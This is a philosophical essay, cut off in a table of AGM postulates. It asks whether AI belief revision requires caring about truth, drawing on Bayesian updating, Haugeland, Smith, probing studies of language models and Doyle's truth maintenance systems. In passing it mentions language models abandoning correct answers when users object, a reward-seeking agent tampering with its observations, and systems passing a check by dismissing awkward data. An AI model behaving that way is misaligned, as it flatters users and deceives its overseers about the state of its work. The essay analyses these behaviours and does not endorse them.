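# Belief revision in artificial general intelligence, and whether it requires caring about truth

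## What belief revision is and what caring about truth could mean

Belief revision is changing beliefs in response to new information, including giving up old beliefs that conflict with it. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists study it. It matters for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle roughly the range of problems people can, because no such machine could start with a complete and correct picture of the world.

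*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from the reports of one station, which measures temperature, rainfall and wind speed. One day the wind gauge jams, and every later report gives "no wind". A capable system that learns of the fault stops repeating the report and instead estimates the wind speed from how windy the place usually is, or from the measurements that are still reliable.

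One philosophical argument holds that machines cannot do this across the board, because it takes something that they lack. It has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires belief revision.
2. Belief revision requires caring about truth.
3. Machines do not care about truth.

If all three premises are true, machines cannot be generally intelligent. The philosophers John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith have defended the second, arguing roughly that nothing knows about the world unless it cares whether it is right about it.

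The premise about general intelligence is the least controversial. Friedl and colleagues build on a theorem by two of them, Jon Richens and Tom Everitt. It implies that, for almost all environments, an agent that chooses nearly optimally however its environment shifts represents the causes and effects around it nearly correctly. The theorem is an idealisation and covers only decisions that do not alter the agent's surroundings. AI research agents, which run their own experiments, offer a more practical check. Some keep hypotheses that their results have refuted, and this makes their science worse.

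Most of the evidence bears on whether belief revision requires caring about truth. Truth maintenance systems are computer programs that revise stored beliefs without wanting anything. Two idealised agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only accurate beliefs, help separate an interest in truth from other goals. A third wants reward, the number its designers built it to make large, and can tamper with what it observes, so its goal may stop giving it a reason to hold true beliefs. Whether machines care about truth is partly an empirical question, and the systems to examine are today's language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further for conversation. Some drop correct answers when a user objects, and researchers have deliberately trained others to believe falsehoods.

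### Beliefs, and how they go out of date

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides what a system infers and does. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In *Belief Revision Theory*, Lin gives the example of Ann, who may believe that it will rain tomorrow or may be 95 per cent confident that it will. Her belief is all-or-nothing, but her confidence is a matter of degree and could also be 50 or 50.1 per cent.

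A world-model is all the representations a system uses to predict what will happen. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a very small one. Researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. They could then tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Evidence is information that bears on whether some part of a world-model is right, such as a gauge reading or a failed prediction.

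Evidence can conflict with a world-model because the model was wrong all along or because the world has since changed, and the two cases call for different revisions. If the wind gauge jammed on Tuesday, the weather system should distrust the readings from Tuesday onwards and keep its beliefs about last month's wind. If an engineer discovers that the gauge never worked, the system should drop those beliefs too.

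The same sentence can call for different conclusions in the two situations. Suppose the system believes that exactly one of two gauges works, but doesn't know which. If an engineer inspects gauge A and reports that it works, the system should conclude that gauge B is broken. Now suppose the engineer instead makes sure that gauge A works, repairing it if necessary. The system again learns that gauge A works, but it learns nothing about gauge B, and it has to give up the belief that only one gauge works.

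The repaired gauge is an exception to a general rule that Lin calls Preservation, under which an agent keeps all its beliefs whenever new information is compatible with them. The rule is therefore plausible only when the world doesn't change. Even then, it faces an apparent counterexample, which Lin adapts from Robert Stalnaker. An agent believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so she drops her beliefs about those two and keeps the one about Satie. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots too. This is compatible with her remaining beliefs, which don't rule out that Verdi was French. Yet she sensibly stops believing that Satie is French, since all three might be Italian. Lin allows that defenders of Preservation might be able to explain the case away.

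### Bayes' rule, and the choice of what to look at

For credences the standard account is Bayesian. Bayes' rule relates an agent's credence in a hypothesis H, given evidence E, to the credences that it has before the evidence comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Conditionalization further requires an agent who learns E, and nothing stronger, to adopt P(H | E) as its new credence in H.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who must judge whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose that in attacks of a certain kind the player is offside one time in ten. Out of 1,000 such attacks, 100 players are offside, and the linesmen flag 99 of them. The other 900 are onside, and the linesmen wrongly flag 9. So 99 of the 108 flags are correct, and a referee who sees a flag should raise their credence that the player is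 offside from 0.1 to 99/108, or about 0.92.

A second referee in the same paper wrongly thinks that the linesmen have taken bribes and flag for whichever team they want to win. This referee considers the flag equally likely whether or not the player is offside, so P(E | H) equals P(E) and the credence in H stays at 0.1. The referee follows Bayes' rule exactly but learns nothing from the flag about whether the player is offside. Conditionalization keeps credences consistent with a world-model, and if that model gives no credence to the linesmen being honest, no number of correct flags will correct it. A referee who gave even a small credence to their honesty could correct the mistake, because video replays that kept agreeing with the flags would raise that credence.

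Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed, covers uncertain evidence. If experience changes the credence in E to a value q below 1, the new credence in H is q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not-E). A referee who glimpses the flag through heavy rain and is 80 per cent sure that it went up should then have a credence of about 0.73 in offside.

Both rules concern updating, which is what a system does with evidence it already has. Inquiry is the choice of what evidence to seek, attend to or avoid. The discovery of Neptune involved both updating and inquiry. Astronomers updated when they inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The inquiry came in September 1846, when Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the spot and, as Friedl and colleagues recount, corrected the calculated position by one degree. Bayes' rule by itself does not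 determine whether to look. A system could update perfectly and never look at evidence that might contradict its beliefs, so inquiry quite possibly requires an interest in truth even if updating does not.

### Four things that caring about truth can mean

The argument against machine intelligence rests on two premises, that belief revision requires caring about truth and that machines don't care about truth. It works only if "caring about truth" means the same thing in both, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

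In the weakest sense, caring about truth means truth-tracking, where a system's beliefs change as the facts change, whatever the system wants. A thermostat does something like this. A metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch, so the state of the switch follows the temperature. Few people would call that state a belief, and the thermostat has no wants. If someone holds a candle under it, it shuts off the heating in a cold room and cannot detect the mistake.

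A gambler has an instrumental interest in truth, wanting true beliefs because they help to win money. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a scheme that ties payment closely to the accuracy of forecasts. Someone who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the forecast event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. A gambler whose real credence is 0.7 expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents by announcing certainty. But this interest in truth extends only to beliefs that affect the gambler's winnings. The same gambler has no reason to wonder about a race with no bet on it, and may be glad if everyone else believes something false about the favourite.

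A scholar who spends ten years trying to date a manuscript may have a final interest in truth, which means wanting the answer for its own sake. The scholar may still never get the date right if only late copies survive. Accuracy does not require such an interest either, since a thermostat can register the temperature correctly without wanting anything. An interest in truth also does not guarantee that the scholar will be willing to abandon a favourite dating method when it starts to give absurd results.

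That willingness is part of a commitment to truth, which means holding oneself answerable to how things are and being ready to give up beliefs and practices that fail. Judges should have this commitment. A judge may find a boundary dispute tedious and earns the same salary whoever wins, but must still hear unwelcome evidence, give reasons and accept reversal on appeal. If a forensic test turns out to have helped convict innocent people, a committed judge regrets the verdicts and also stops relying on the test. Commitment does not ensure success, since a lying witness can mislead even the best judge.

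Good scholars are usually both committed and curious, and many people care about truth in all four ways at once. But the argument depends on which sense is meant. If caring means only truth-tracking, belief revision may well require it, but machines can do it. If caring means commitment, it is much more plausible that present machines lack it, but much less obvious that revising beliefs well requires it. Some philosophers would try to connect these two senses by arguing that belief by its nature aims at truth.

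### What it would take for a machine to have beliefs

Belief revision requires beliefs, and many people doubt that machines have any. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes over language models to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. A common objection to attributing beliefs to a language model is that it merely predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a system's training with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Similarly, a model might track which sentences are true because this helps it predict text.

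One proposal gives four criteria for calling something inside a language model belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers use probes to look for candidates. A probe is a small separate program that classifies a sentence as true or false based on the model's internal activity as it processes that sentence.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right about facts the model should have learned, but accuracy alone is not sufficient. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had evidently found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence requires the readings to roughly obey the laws of probability,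 extend to combinations such as "A and B", and agree for two wordings of the same fact. Coherence is not sufficient either, because a probe could instead be tracking what most Westerners believe, which is about as coherent as truth.

Uniformity requires that one way of decoding the model work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the interpreter's convenience, and they cite some evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern for truth could differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Use requires that the model rely on the representation to produce its output. If a researcher changed the internal pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that would be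 evidence of use.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested language models against all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since steering their internal activity along the directions the probes had found reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions of truth that were consistent across domains, which weakens the earlier evidence against uniformity. Coherence was moderate, but this may be less damaging than it sounds. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) probed 12 models on city locations, medical facts and word definitions. The measured credences were seldom exactly consistent, but the median adjustment needed to make them so was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the domain.

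None of the four criteria covers how beliefs change over time, which matters most for belief revision. Herrmann and Levinstein left this out deliberately, because philosophers agree less about how beliefs at different times should fit together and because the measuring techniques were immature. Later work has begun to study it, with mixed results. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models changed their credences more consistently with Bayes' rule when given evidence in the prompt. But *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments by Falck and colleagues in which language models violated the martingale property, a condition that Bayesian learners must meet. It requires, roughly, that an agent not expect its own credence to drift in a particular direction before any evidence arrives. Those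 experiments date from 2024 and used simple synthetic data, so they are stronger evidence against exact Bayesian updating than against sensible revision in general.

Dies and colleagues also measured how stable a belief is alongside the model's other beliefs. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable. Using measurements taken inside the model, they scored each belief by how many of the other propositions the model did not reject left it above the threshold for belief, as a share of those propositions. In 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and domain, less stable beliefs shifted more under repeated challenge in conversation than more stable ones with matching credences.

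On the dispositional view that Schwitzgebel defends in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, believing something is just having the right pattern of dispositions to behave, to have conscious experiences and to enter further mental states. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will refuse to wear them, feel distaste at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. The mechanism that produces the pattern is irrelevant, as it is to whether someone is an extravert. Because we may not know for a long time whether AI systems are conscious, Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief*" for the pattern without its conscious part. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently gives that answer when asked and answers related questions accordingly.

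Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for roughly this pattern. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions called for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed credence, from the answers to one type of question and used it to predict the answers to the other type. For highly capable models, these predictions ordered cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone, but that doubt now looks out of date for the capable models and for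 questions with two possible answers.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reject the dispositional view. They hold that beliefs are stored representations, which count as beliefs because of how a mind acquires, stores and changes them. One of their examples is the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street and a certain railway were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. They explain such inconsistencies by arguing that the mind keeps beliefs in separate stores and does not consult them together, and they doubt that an appeal to dispositions can do more than redescribe the inconsistencies. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that representational theories require too many assumptions about how minds are built. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language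 models have internal representations, but regard the evidence that they have stable dispositions to act as inconclusive.

The disagreement affects what counts as a failed revision. Suppose the weather system reports that its gauge has jammed, then advises a sailor to stay in port because there is no wind. For Schwitzgebel this would be an in-between case, in which the system has only part of the pattern that makes up the new belief*. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that it holds two contradictory beliefs in separate stores and has not yet brought them together. Neither diagnosis includes caring about truth in any sense stronger than tracking it, and neither do the four criteria. Anyone who thinks revision requires more has to say what a system would still be unable to do if it met all four criteria and changed its beliefs as the evidence warranted.

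## Haugeland and Smith on why knowing requires caring

John Haugeland wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". The essay is about reading, and the caring it describes is mostly a reader's concern for herself. He connected caring to truth only later, when he argued that nobody can be right or wrong about anything without a commitment to getting it right. That argument is the strongest case for the premise that belief revision requires caring about truth.

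### What a reader has to care about

Haugeland asked what a machine would need, beyond grammar and a dictionary, to understand ordinary English. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", only someone who knows what people do with wet raincoats can tell that "it" means the raincoat. Stories require more. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes on Haugeland's essay, reproduces his tale of Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook snags on a rock, then suddenly comes loose, and Khoja falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The tale never mentions his mistake, so readers have to work it out from the whole situation.

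Haugeland introduced caring with another story, about a friend whose white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. A translator working into German has to choose among several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland thought that a translator could choose correctly only by seeing that the episode was embarrassing, and that only a being with a sense of itself could see that.

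In 1979, caring was supposed to explain an ability that machines lacked, but they now have much of it. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, reports that ChatGPT interprets the raincoat sentence correctly, and grants that today's language models appear to meet all of Haugeland's conditions except caring. Lemelin still defends him, arguing that processing a text without caring does not count as reading. Unlike the original claim, this one does not depend on the machine getting anything wrong. Haugeland's later work offers a reason to believe it.

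### How anything can be wrong about the world

The later work concerns intentionality. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines this as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Maps and road signs are about other things only because people use them that way, and Haugeland called their intentionality derivative. Intentionality that does not come from elsewhere is original. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, he said that asking how anything can be about anything is ultimately asking how there can be a difference between being right and being wrong about things that depends on the things themselves.

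Agreement among people cannot supply that difference. If everyone in a village treats a nod as the proper greeting, then it is the proper greeting, but the whole village can be wrong about whether the river will flood. Haugeland's essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) holds that any account of objectivity must allow for the possibility that everyone is wrong.

The ability to recognise things is not enough by itself to tell when two findings conflict. Jackman, in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, uses the example of someone who takes a distant animal for a deer, then walks up to it and sees a cow. These findings conflict only if deer do not turn into cows. Haugeland called principles of this kind constitutive standards. They determine what it is to be a thing of a certain sort, and so which combinations of findings are possible.

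Haugeland's main example is chess. Its standards determine what a rook is, whatever it is made of. They also create what he called an excluded zone, the situations that players could recognise but that the standards rule out. Suppose a player counts nine white pawns. The standards allow eight, so something has gone wrong. She may have taken a bishop for a pawn, or a child may have added a piece. To catch the error, she needs to recognise the pieces and tell whether what she finds accords with the standards. She must also refuse to accept the ninth pawn. She has to find out what happened and correct it or, if she cannot, stop treating what is in front of her as a game of chess. If she shrugged and played on, and would have done the same with any other violation, nothing on the board could show that she had made a mistake.

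The refusal has to be stubborn because, as Haugeland wrote, testing is a farce if people revise their skills or standards casually, "at the first sign of trouble". If someone saw a deer seem to turn into a cow and immediately decided that deer do turn into cows, they would have nothing left to test their eyesight against.

In science the standards are the basic laws. McManus, in *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of 'Dasein'*, explains how this works in Haugeland's late essays on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The laws of physics determine what mass, force and energy are, and so constrain how the results of different experiments can be related. When results violate these constraints, a physicist first checks the experiments again. If every check confirms the results, the laws come into doubt. This is more serious than an ordinary mistake, because physicists relied on the same laws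 to design their instruments and interpret the readings.

Astronomers have responded to failed predictions both by keeping the theory and by replacing it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's laws and found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and they again looked for an unknown planet. Nobody found one, and in 1915 Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

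Haugeland said in an interview that someone who "didn't give a damn" about conflicts between theory and observation could not be a scientist. He called caring about such conflicts ordinary responsibility. He described a deeper kind of responsibility as facing the possibility that the whole theory may have to be abandoned. He argued that astrology lacks credibility because astrologers do not take such risks.

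His argument about belief revision can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. A system can revise a belief only if it has a state that could be wrong about something.
2. A state can be wrong about something only if there are standards that rule out some combinations of results.
3. Standards rule out nothing unless someone upholds them, by noticing violations, refusing to ignore them, and then repairing the practice or giving it up.
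4. To uphold standards in this way is to care how things are.

If all four are right, a system that doesn't care has no beliefs to revise. The caring in question is commitment to truth.

### Why changing a stored sentence is not enough

Suppose a weather program stores the sentence "no wind", then deletes it when an engineer types in that the wind gauge has jammed. Most people would say the program has changed its mind.

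Haugeland's theory implies that the program has not changed a belief. The program is like a clerk who cannot read Greek and has been told to cross out every line of a Greek ledger that has a red mark beside it. The ledger becomes more accurate, but the clerk has not changed any belief about what it records. Likewise, the sentence "no wind" is about the wind only because meteorologists use it that way, and it was false by their standards. If the programmer had written the rule differently, the program would have deleted a true sentence just as readily.

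Haugeland supported this contrast by telling Pagondiotis that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, but a computer cannot refuse to execute whichever program has the highest priority. A rule for removing contradictions would be just another program. An obvious reply is that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is also following a rule, one with a higher priority. Haugeland called this reply "absurd, and even vile", but that does not answer it, and people did not choose how their brains work either.

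Haugeland's account also allows for believers who are not very committed. He said that the readiness to give up a whole theory must exist "at least sometimes and in some people". So a bored laboratory technician can presumably have beliefs about electrons because other physicists uphold the standards. If so, it is unclear why a machine in the same laboratory could not have them too. Haugeland might answer that the technician is able to start caring, but then the requirement would be only the capacity to care, and a system could revise many beliefs without ever using that capacity.

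### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith defended a similar view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), applying it to neural networks as well as older programs. He called what computers do "reckoning". Haugeland had opened an essay on cognitive science with Thomas Hobbes's 1651 remark that "Reasoning is but reckoning". For Smith, a reckoning system manipulates representations without understanding what they are about, and cannot hold their content to account. He contrasted this with judgment, which he described as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

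As Keer explains in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a system with judgment defers to the world, meaning it knows that the world takes precedence when a representation disagrees with it. Smith added that the system must also care about the difference between appearance and reality.

In the *London Review of Books*, Paul Taylor describes Smith's example of the islands of Georgian Bay in Ontario. A map shows the islands with clear outlines, but in an aerial photograph that includes the ground under the water, it is hard to tell where each island ends, or even how many there are. Smith concluded that dividing the world into separate objects is an achievement of intelligence, and that every way of doing it simplifies. Taylor adds an example from medical computing, where one standard terminology classes arteries as soft tissue, so it lists an aortic aneurysm as a soft tissue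 disorder. He suggests that people cope with such oddities because they understand that their ideas are imperfect.

In belief revision, conditionalization spreads credence over hypotheses the agent already has, but it has no rule for when to replace them. A system could update flawlessly on whether a bay has 40 or 41 islands and never consider that the question has no definite answer. Someone who thinks a map of the bay has to fit the bay itself is more likely to notice this.

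In Smith's most concrete example, a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its slot, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, and the file ends up on the trickster's stick. For Smith, the computer cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that fits it at that moment, which is a deeper problem than failing to notice the swap.

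A computer that checked serial numbers would catch many such swaps. Smith could object that it has merely exchanged one description for another, since a forged serial number would fool it, but a good enough forgery would fool a person too. Once the swap is discovered, the user looks for her own stick because she wanted the file there, whereas an ordinary computer does nothing after reporting a successful copy. This difference in behaviour is more telling, though an engineer could try to remove it.

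Elsewhere it is harder to say what a system without judgment would get wrong. Keer, who is sympathetic to Smith's account, finds it hard to tell which parts describe a specific mechanism and which express a general vision. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after Smith's death, Mitchell thinks that he is still right and that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. But she counts fluent conversation and gold medals in mathematics competitions as reckoning. If any success can count as reckoning, success cannot be evidence of judgment, and failures can be evidence that judgment is missing only if someone says in advance which failures to expect.

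### Machines and evidence of their own

In *The Human and the Mechanical*, the linguists Giannakidou and Mari (2024) draw on Smith but start from what people do when they assert something. A speaker who says "It is raining" is fully committed to its truth. "It must be raining" expresses partial commitment, and "It might be raining" only leaves the possibility open. Someone watching the rain through a window would not say "It must be raining," because she knows that it is.

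A speaker chooses among these sentences by making what Giannakidou and Mari call a veridicality judgment, an assessment of how far to commit to the truth of a sentence. The judgment draws on exogenous evidence, which comes from the world, like the sight of wet streets or a report from a reliable friend. It also draws on endogenous factors, the speaker's own preferences, expectations and private beliefs, which affect how much she trusts the evidence. Giannakidou and Mari argue that ChatGPT has plenty of text but lacks both, because it cannot compare its text with reality and has no perspective of its own. They conclude that it cannot have beliefs, even false ones, and so cannot lie. In their view, the closest it could come to a concept of truth is whatever occurs most often in its data.

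The endogenous part gives little support to the idea that good updating needs caring. Giannakidou and Mari use it to explain why people ignore evidence. In one example, a speaker with an irrational hatred of Russian writers denies that *War and Peace* is a masterpiece. They also say that believers in conspiracy theories suppress the evidence and rely on the subjective part alone. A system without such preferences might well update better. It would still need to judge which sources to trust, but it could do so using background beliefs about them, without any desires.

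The charge that AI lacks contact with reality is more serious, at least against a chatbot that learns only from text. It doesn't apply to a weather system connected to a gauge or a research agent that runs experiments. Even for systems trained on text, Giannakidou and Mari go too far when they say there is "absolutely no evidence" of anything remotely like forming representations of the world. The Othello model's internal record of the board is such evidence. Giannakidou and Mari also start from the Aristotelian premise that inanimate things lack reason by definition, which nobody who thinks machines can reason will accept.

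### Could a machine do the work without caring?

Functionalists define mental states by the role they play, whatever they are made of. They can accept most of Haugeland's argument and dispute only that upholding standards requires caring. A machine could store standards, compare its findings with them and flag any violation. It could recheck its instruments before giving up either the standard or the finding, keep investigating the conflict until it found the cause, and replace the standard if every repair failed. Engineers can specify each of these operations, and none obviously requires the machine to have anything at stake.

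Two objections to Haugeland's account strengthen this reply. Jackman points out that constitutive standards, as Haugeland describes them, can prove unworkable but never false, because to change them is "to change the game itself". Suppose people discovered that all cats had always been robots, a possibility the philosopher Hilary Putnam once raised. If being an animal is part of the standard for cats, Haugeland has to say that there never were any cats. Jackman finds it more natural to say that people had been wrong about cats. On that view the standards are ordinary beliefs held more firmly, and a Bayesian system could represent them with credences close to 1.

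The other objection, from McManus, is that if observations make sense only within a theory's framework, they seem to be lost when the framework collapses, and so cannot guide anyone to a better theory. Yet the measurements of Mercury's orbit that conflicted with Newton's theory became some of the best evidence for Einstein's. Haugeland's account has trouble explaining the largest revisions in science as cases of learning, which an account of belief revision ought to be able to do.

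The best reply on Haugeland's behalf is that a machine's repair routine needs some test of success, such as having no unresolved conflicts on its list, and the machine could pass such a test without fixing the underlying problem. It could dismiss an awkward reading as noise, loosen the standard until everything fits, or stop taking the measurement. A bookkeeper whose accounts are forty pounds short could likewise make them balance by entering forty pounds under "sundries", but if she wants to know where the money went, she will keep looking without needing a list of forbidden tricks. A designer can prohibit the shortcuts that come to mind, but an intelligent system working on new problems will come across others. There is also no simple rule for when to stop repairing a theory and start again. Astronomers found Neptune by positing an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit,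 but the same approach failed for Mercury.

Functionalists can answer that looking for the cause of a conflict, even in situations nobody foresaw, is still a disposition. Engineers might train a system to have it without listing the shortcuts. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) similarly suggests that people might eventually get computers to give a damn by selecting better models over many generations, as breeders do with animals.

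This answer raises the question of what "caring" means. If caring is just the disposition to pursue the cause of a conflict, revising beliefs well in unfamiliar situations probably requires it, but a machine could have it. Smith seems to leave this possibility open, since in a passage Mitchell quotes he allows that an "understander" could be a human, an AI or "whatever". If caring is something more, such as having a life that can go well or badly, a machine might revise its beliefs as well as any scientist without it. Such a machine would still lack responsibility for its conclusions, and perhaps understanding, and some philosophers would refuse to call its states beliefs. Responsibility matters in its own right, because a hospital needs someone who can answer for a diagnosis. But the argument against machine intelligence requires that machines revise their beliefs badly, and the richer notion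 of caring doesn't show that they must.

### The failure to look for

The rejoinder about shortcuts suggests a prediction about today's systems, though Haugeland and Smith did not state one. A system that does not care about truth would carry on despite a conflict between two of its results, or get rid of the conflict by a trick, even when it could say, if asked, that they cannot both be right and had the means to find out which is wrong. This should happen most often when no instruction or reward calls for a check and checking would slow down the assigned task. Such a system would also tend to persist with a failing method until someone told it to stop. Ordinary mistakes would not confirm the prediction, because committed people make them too. Failing to see that two results conflict would not confirm it either, because that could simply be a lack of ability.

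Some AI research agents notice contradictions in their results and leave them unresolved. Human scientists sometimes do the same, so the agents should be compared with people who have similar tools and deadlines. If a lack of caring causes the failure, the failure should persist as systems become more capable. A failure that disappears with better memory or a longer time limit probably had another cause.

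A system would be evidence against the view if, without prompting and in an unfamiliar field, it traced a conflict to its source even though this hindered its assigned task, and then abandoned a method it had relied on when repairs failed. Haugeland's defenders would then have to accept either that the system cares about truth or that it can revise its beliefs well without caring.

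## Truth maintenance systems: programs that revise beliefs without wanting anything

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published the truth maintenance system, a program that withdraws conclusions when the reasons for them fail. It keeps records for a second program, a problem solver, which draws the inferences. The weather program deletes "no wind" on an engineer's word, but Doyle's program also works out which other conclusions have to go and restores them if the engineer was mistaken. It does this without having any goals. If such a program can revise beliefs well, belief revision does not require caring about truth in any sense stronger than tracking it. If it can't, its failures may show what caring would add.

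### Keeping a record of reasons

Doyle's program has a node for each sentence it might accept, and labels the node "in" or "out". A node is in if the program currently has a good reason for the sentence, and out if it has none. Out does not mean false. "There is wind" and "There is no wind" have separate nodes, and both are out when the program has no evidence about the weather.

The program stores each reason as a justification, which has two lists of nodes. A justification holds when every node on the first list is in and every node on the second list is out. A node is in when at least one of its justifications holds. If both lists are empty, the justification always holds and the sentence is a premise. If the second list contains any nodes, the sentence is an assumption, which the program accepts for lack of evidence against it.

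A harbour weather system with a single wind gauge might start with five nodes:

| Node | Must be in | Must be out | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The gauge reads zero | nothing | nothing | in |
| 2. The gauge has failed | (no justification) | (no justification) | out |
| 3. The gauge works | nothing | 2 | in |
| 4. There is no wind | 1, 3 | nothing | in |
| 5. Sailing boats cannot leave | 4 | nothing | in |

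Now an engineer reports that the gauge has jammed. The problem solver adds her report as a premise, node 6, and gives node 2 a justification with node 6 on its first list, so node 2 comes in. The program then finds every node that depends on node 2, directly or through other nodes, suspends their labels and checks them again. Node 3 requires node 2 to be out, so it goes out. The only justifications for nodes 4 and 5 no longer hold, so they go out too. Node 1 stays in, because the gauge still reads zero. If the engineer later admits that she inspected the wrong gauge, the problem solver withdraws node 6, and the same procedure brings back nodes 3, 4 and 5. The problem solver doesn't have to derive them again, because the program kept their justifications.

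Suspending the labels matters when reasons are circular. Suppose "no wind" supports "the sea is calm", which supports "no wind". If the program only checked whether each node still had a justification that held, both would stay in after the gauge had failed, because each would justify the other. Doyle's program requires the support for every node to start outside the circle, so both go out.

Contradictions call for a further procedure, backtracking. Suppose that the engineer never called, but the harbour also has a camera. Node 7, a premise, is "the camera shows flags flying straight out". Node 8, "the picture is old", is out, so the assumption "the picture is live", node 9, is in. Nodes 7 and 9 justify node 10, "there is wind". Nodes 4 and 10 are now both in, and the problem solver reports a contradiction. The program responds in four steps:

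1. It traces the justifications of nodes 4 and 10 back to the assumptions behind them, which are node 3 (the gauge works) and node 9 (the picture is live).
2. It records that these two assumptions cannot both hold, so that it does not try the combination again.
3. It picks one of them as the culprit, say node 3, and brings in a node that node 3 needs to be out, which is node 2. The justification for node 2 is the recorded conflict together with node 9.
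4. It relabels. Node 2 is in, nodes 3, 4 and 5 go out, and the contradiction is gone.

The program can still revise this result. If the picture turns out to be a day old, node 9 goes out, node 2 loses its support, and "no wind" comes back in.

The weak point is the choice of culprit, because nothing in the justifications favours one choice over the other. If the program had picked node 9, it would have concluded that the picture was old and that there was no wind. A programmer can add a rule that gauges fail more often than cameras, but the algorithm would run just as smoothly with the opposite rule.

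Doyle later called the program a reason maintenance system. This is the more accurate name, because the program records which entries depend on which others and never checks them against the world. He also wrote that it is convenient to think of the entries as beliefs, but that the method applies much more widely.

### The AGM theory

Doyle's program is one way of revising beliefs, while the AGM theory states conditions that any such method should meet. The theory is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the study of belief revision grew out of philosophy and database research, including Doyle's. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, which raise a similar problem, since repealing a law achieves little if other laws still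 imply it.

The theory represents an agent by a belief set K, which contains everything that follows logically from anything in it. No real agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading K as what the agent is committed to believing. There are three operations on K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
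- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

An agent who learns that the gauge has failed first gives up the belief that it has not failed, and then adds the new belief. Revision should also satisfy six basic postulates, in which Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X:

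| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new belief set contains all its own consequences |
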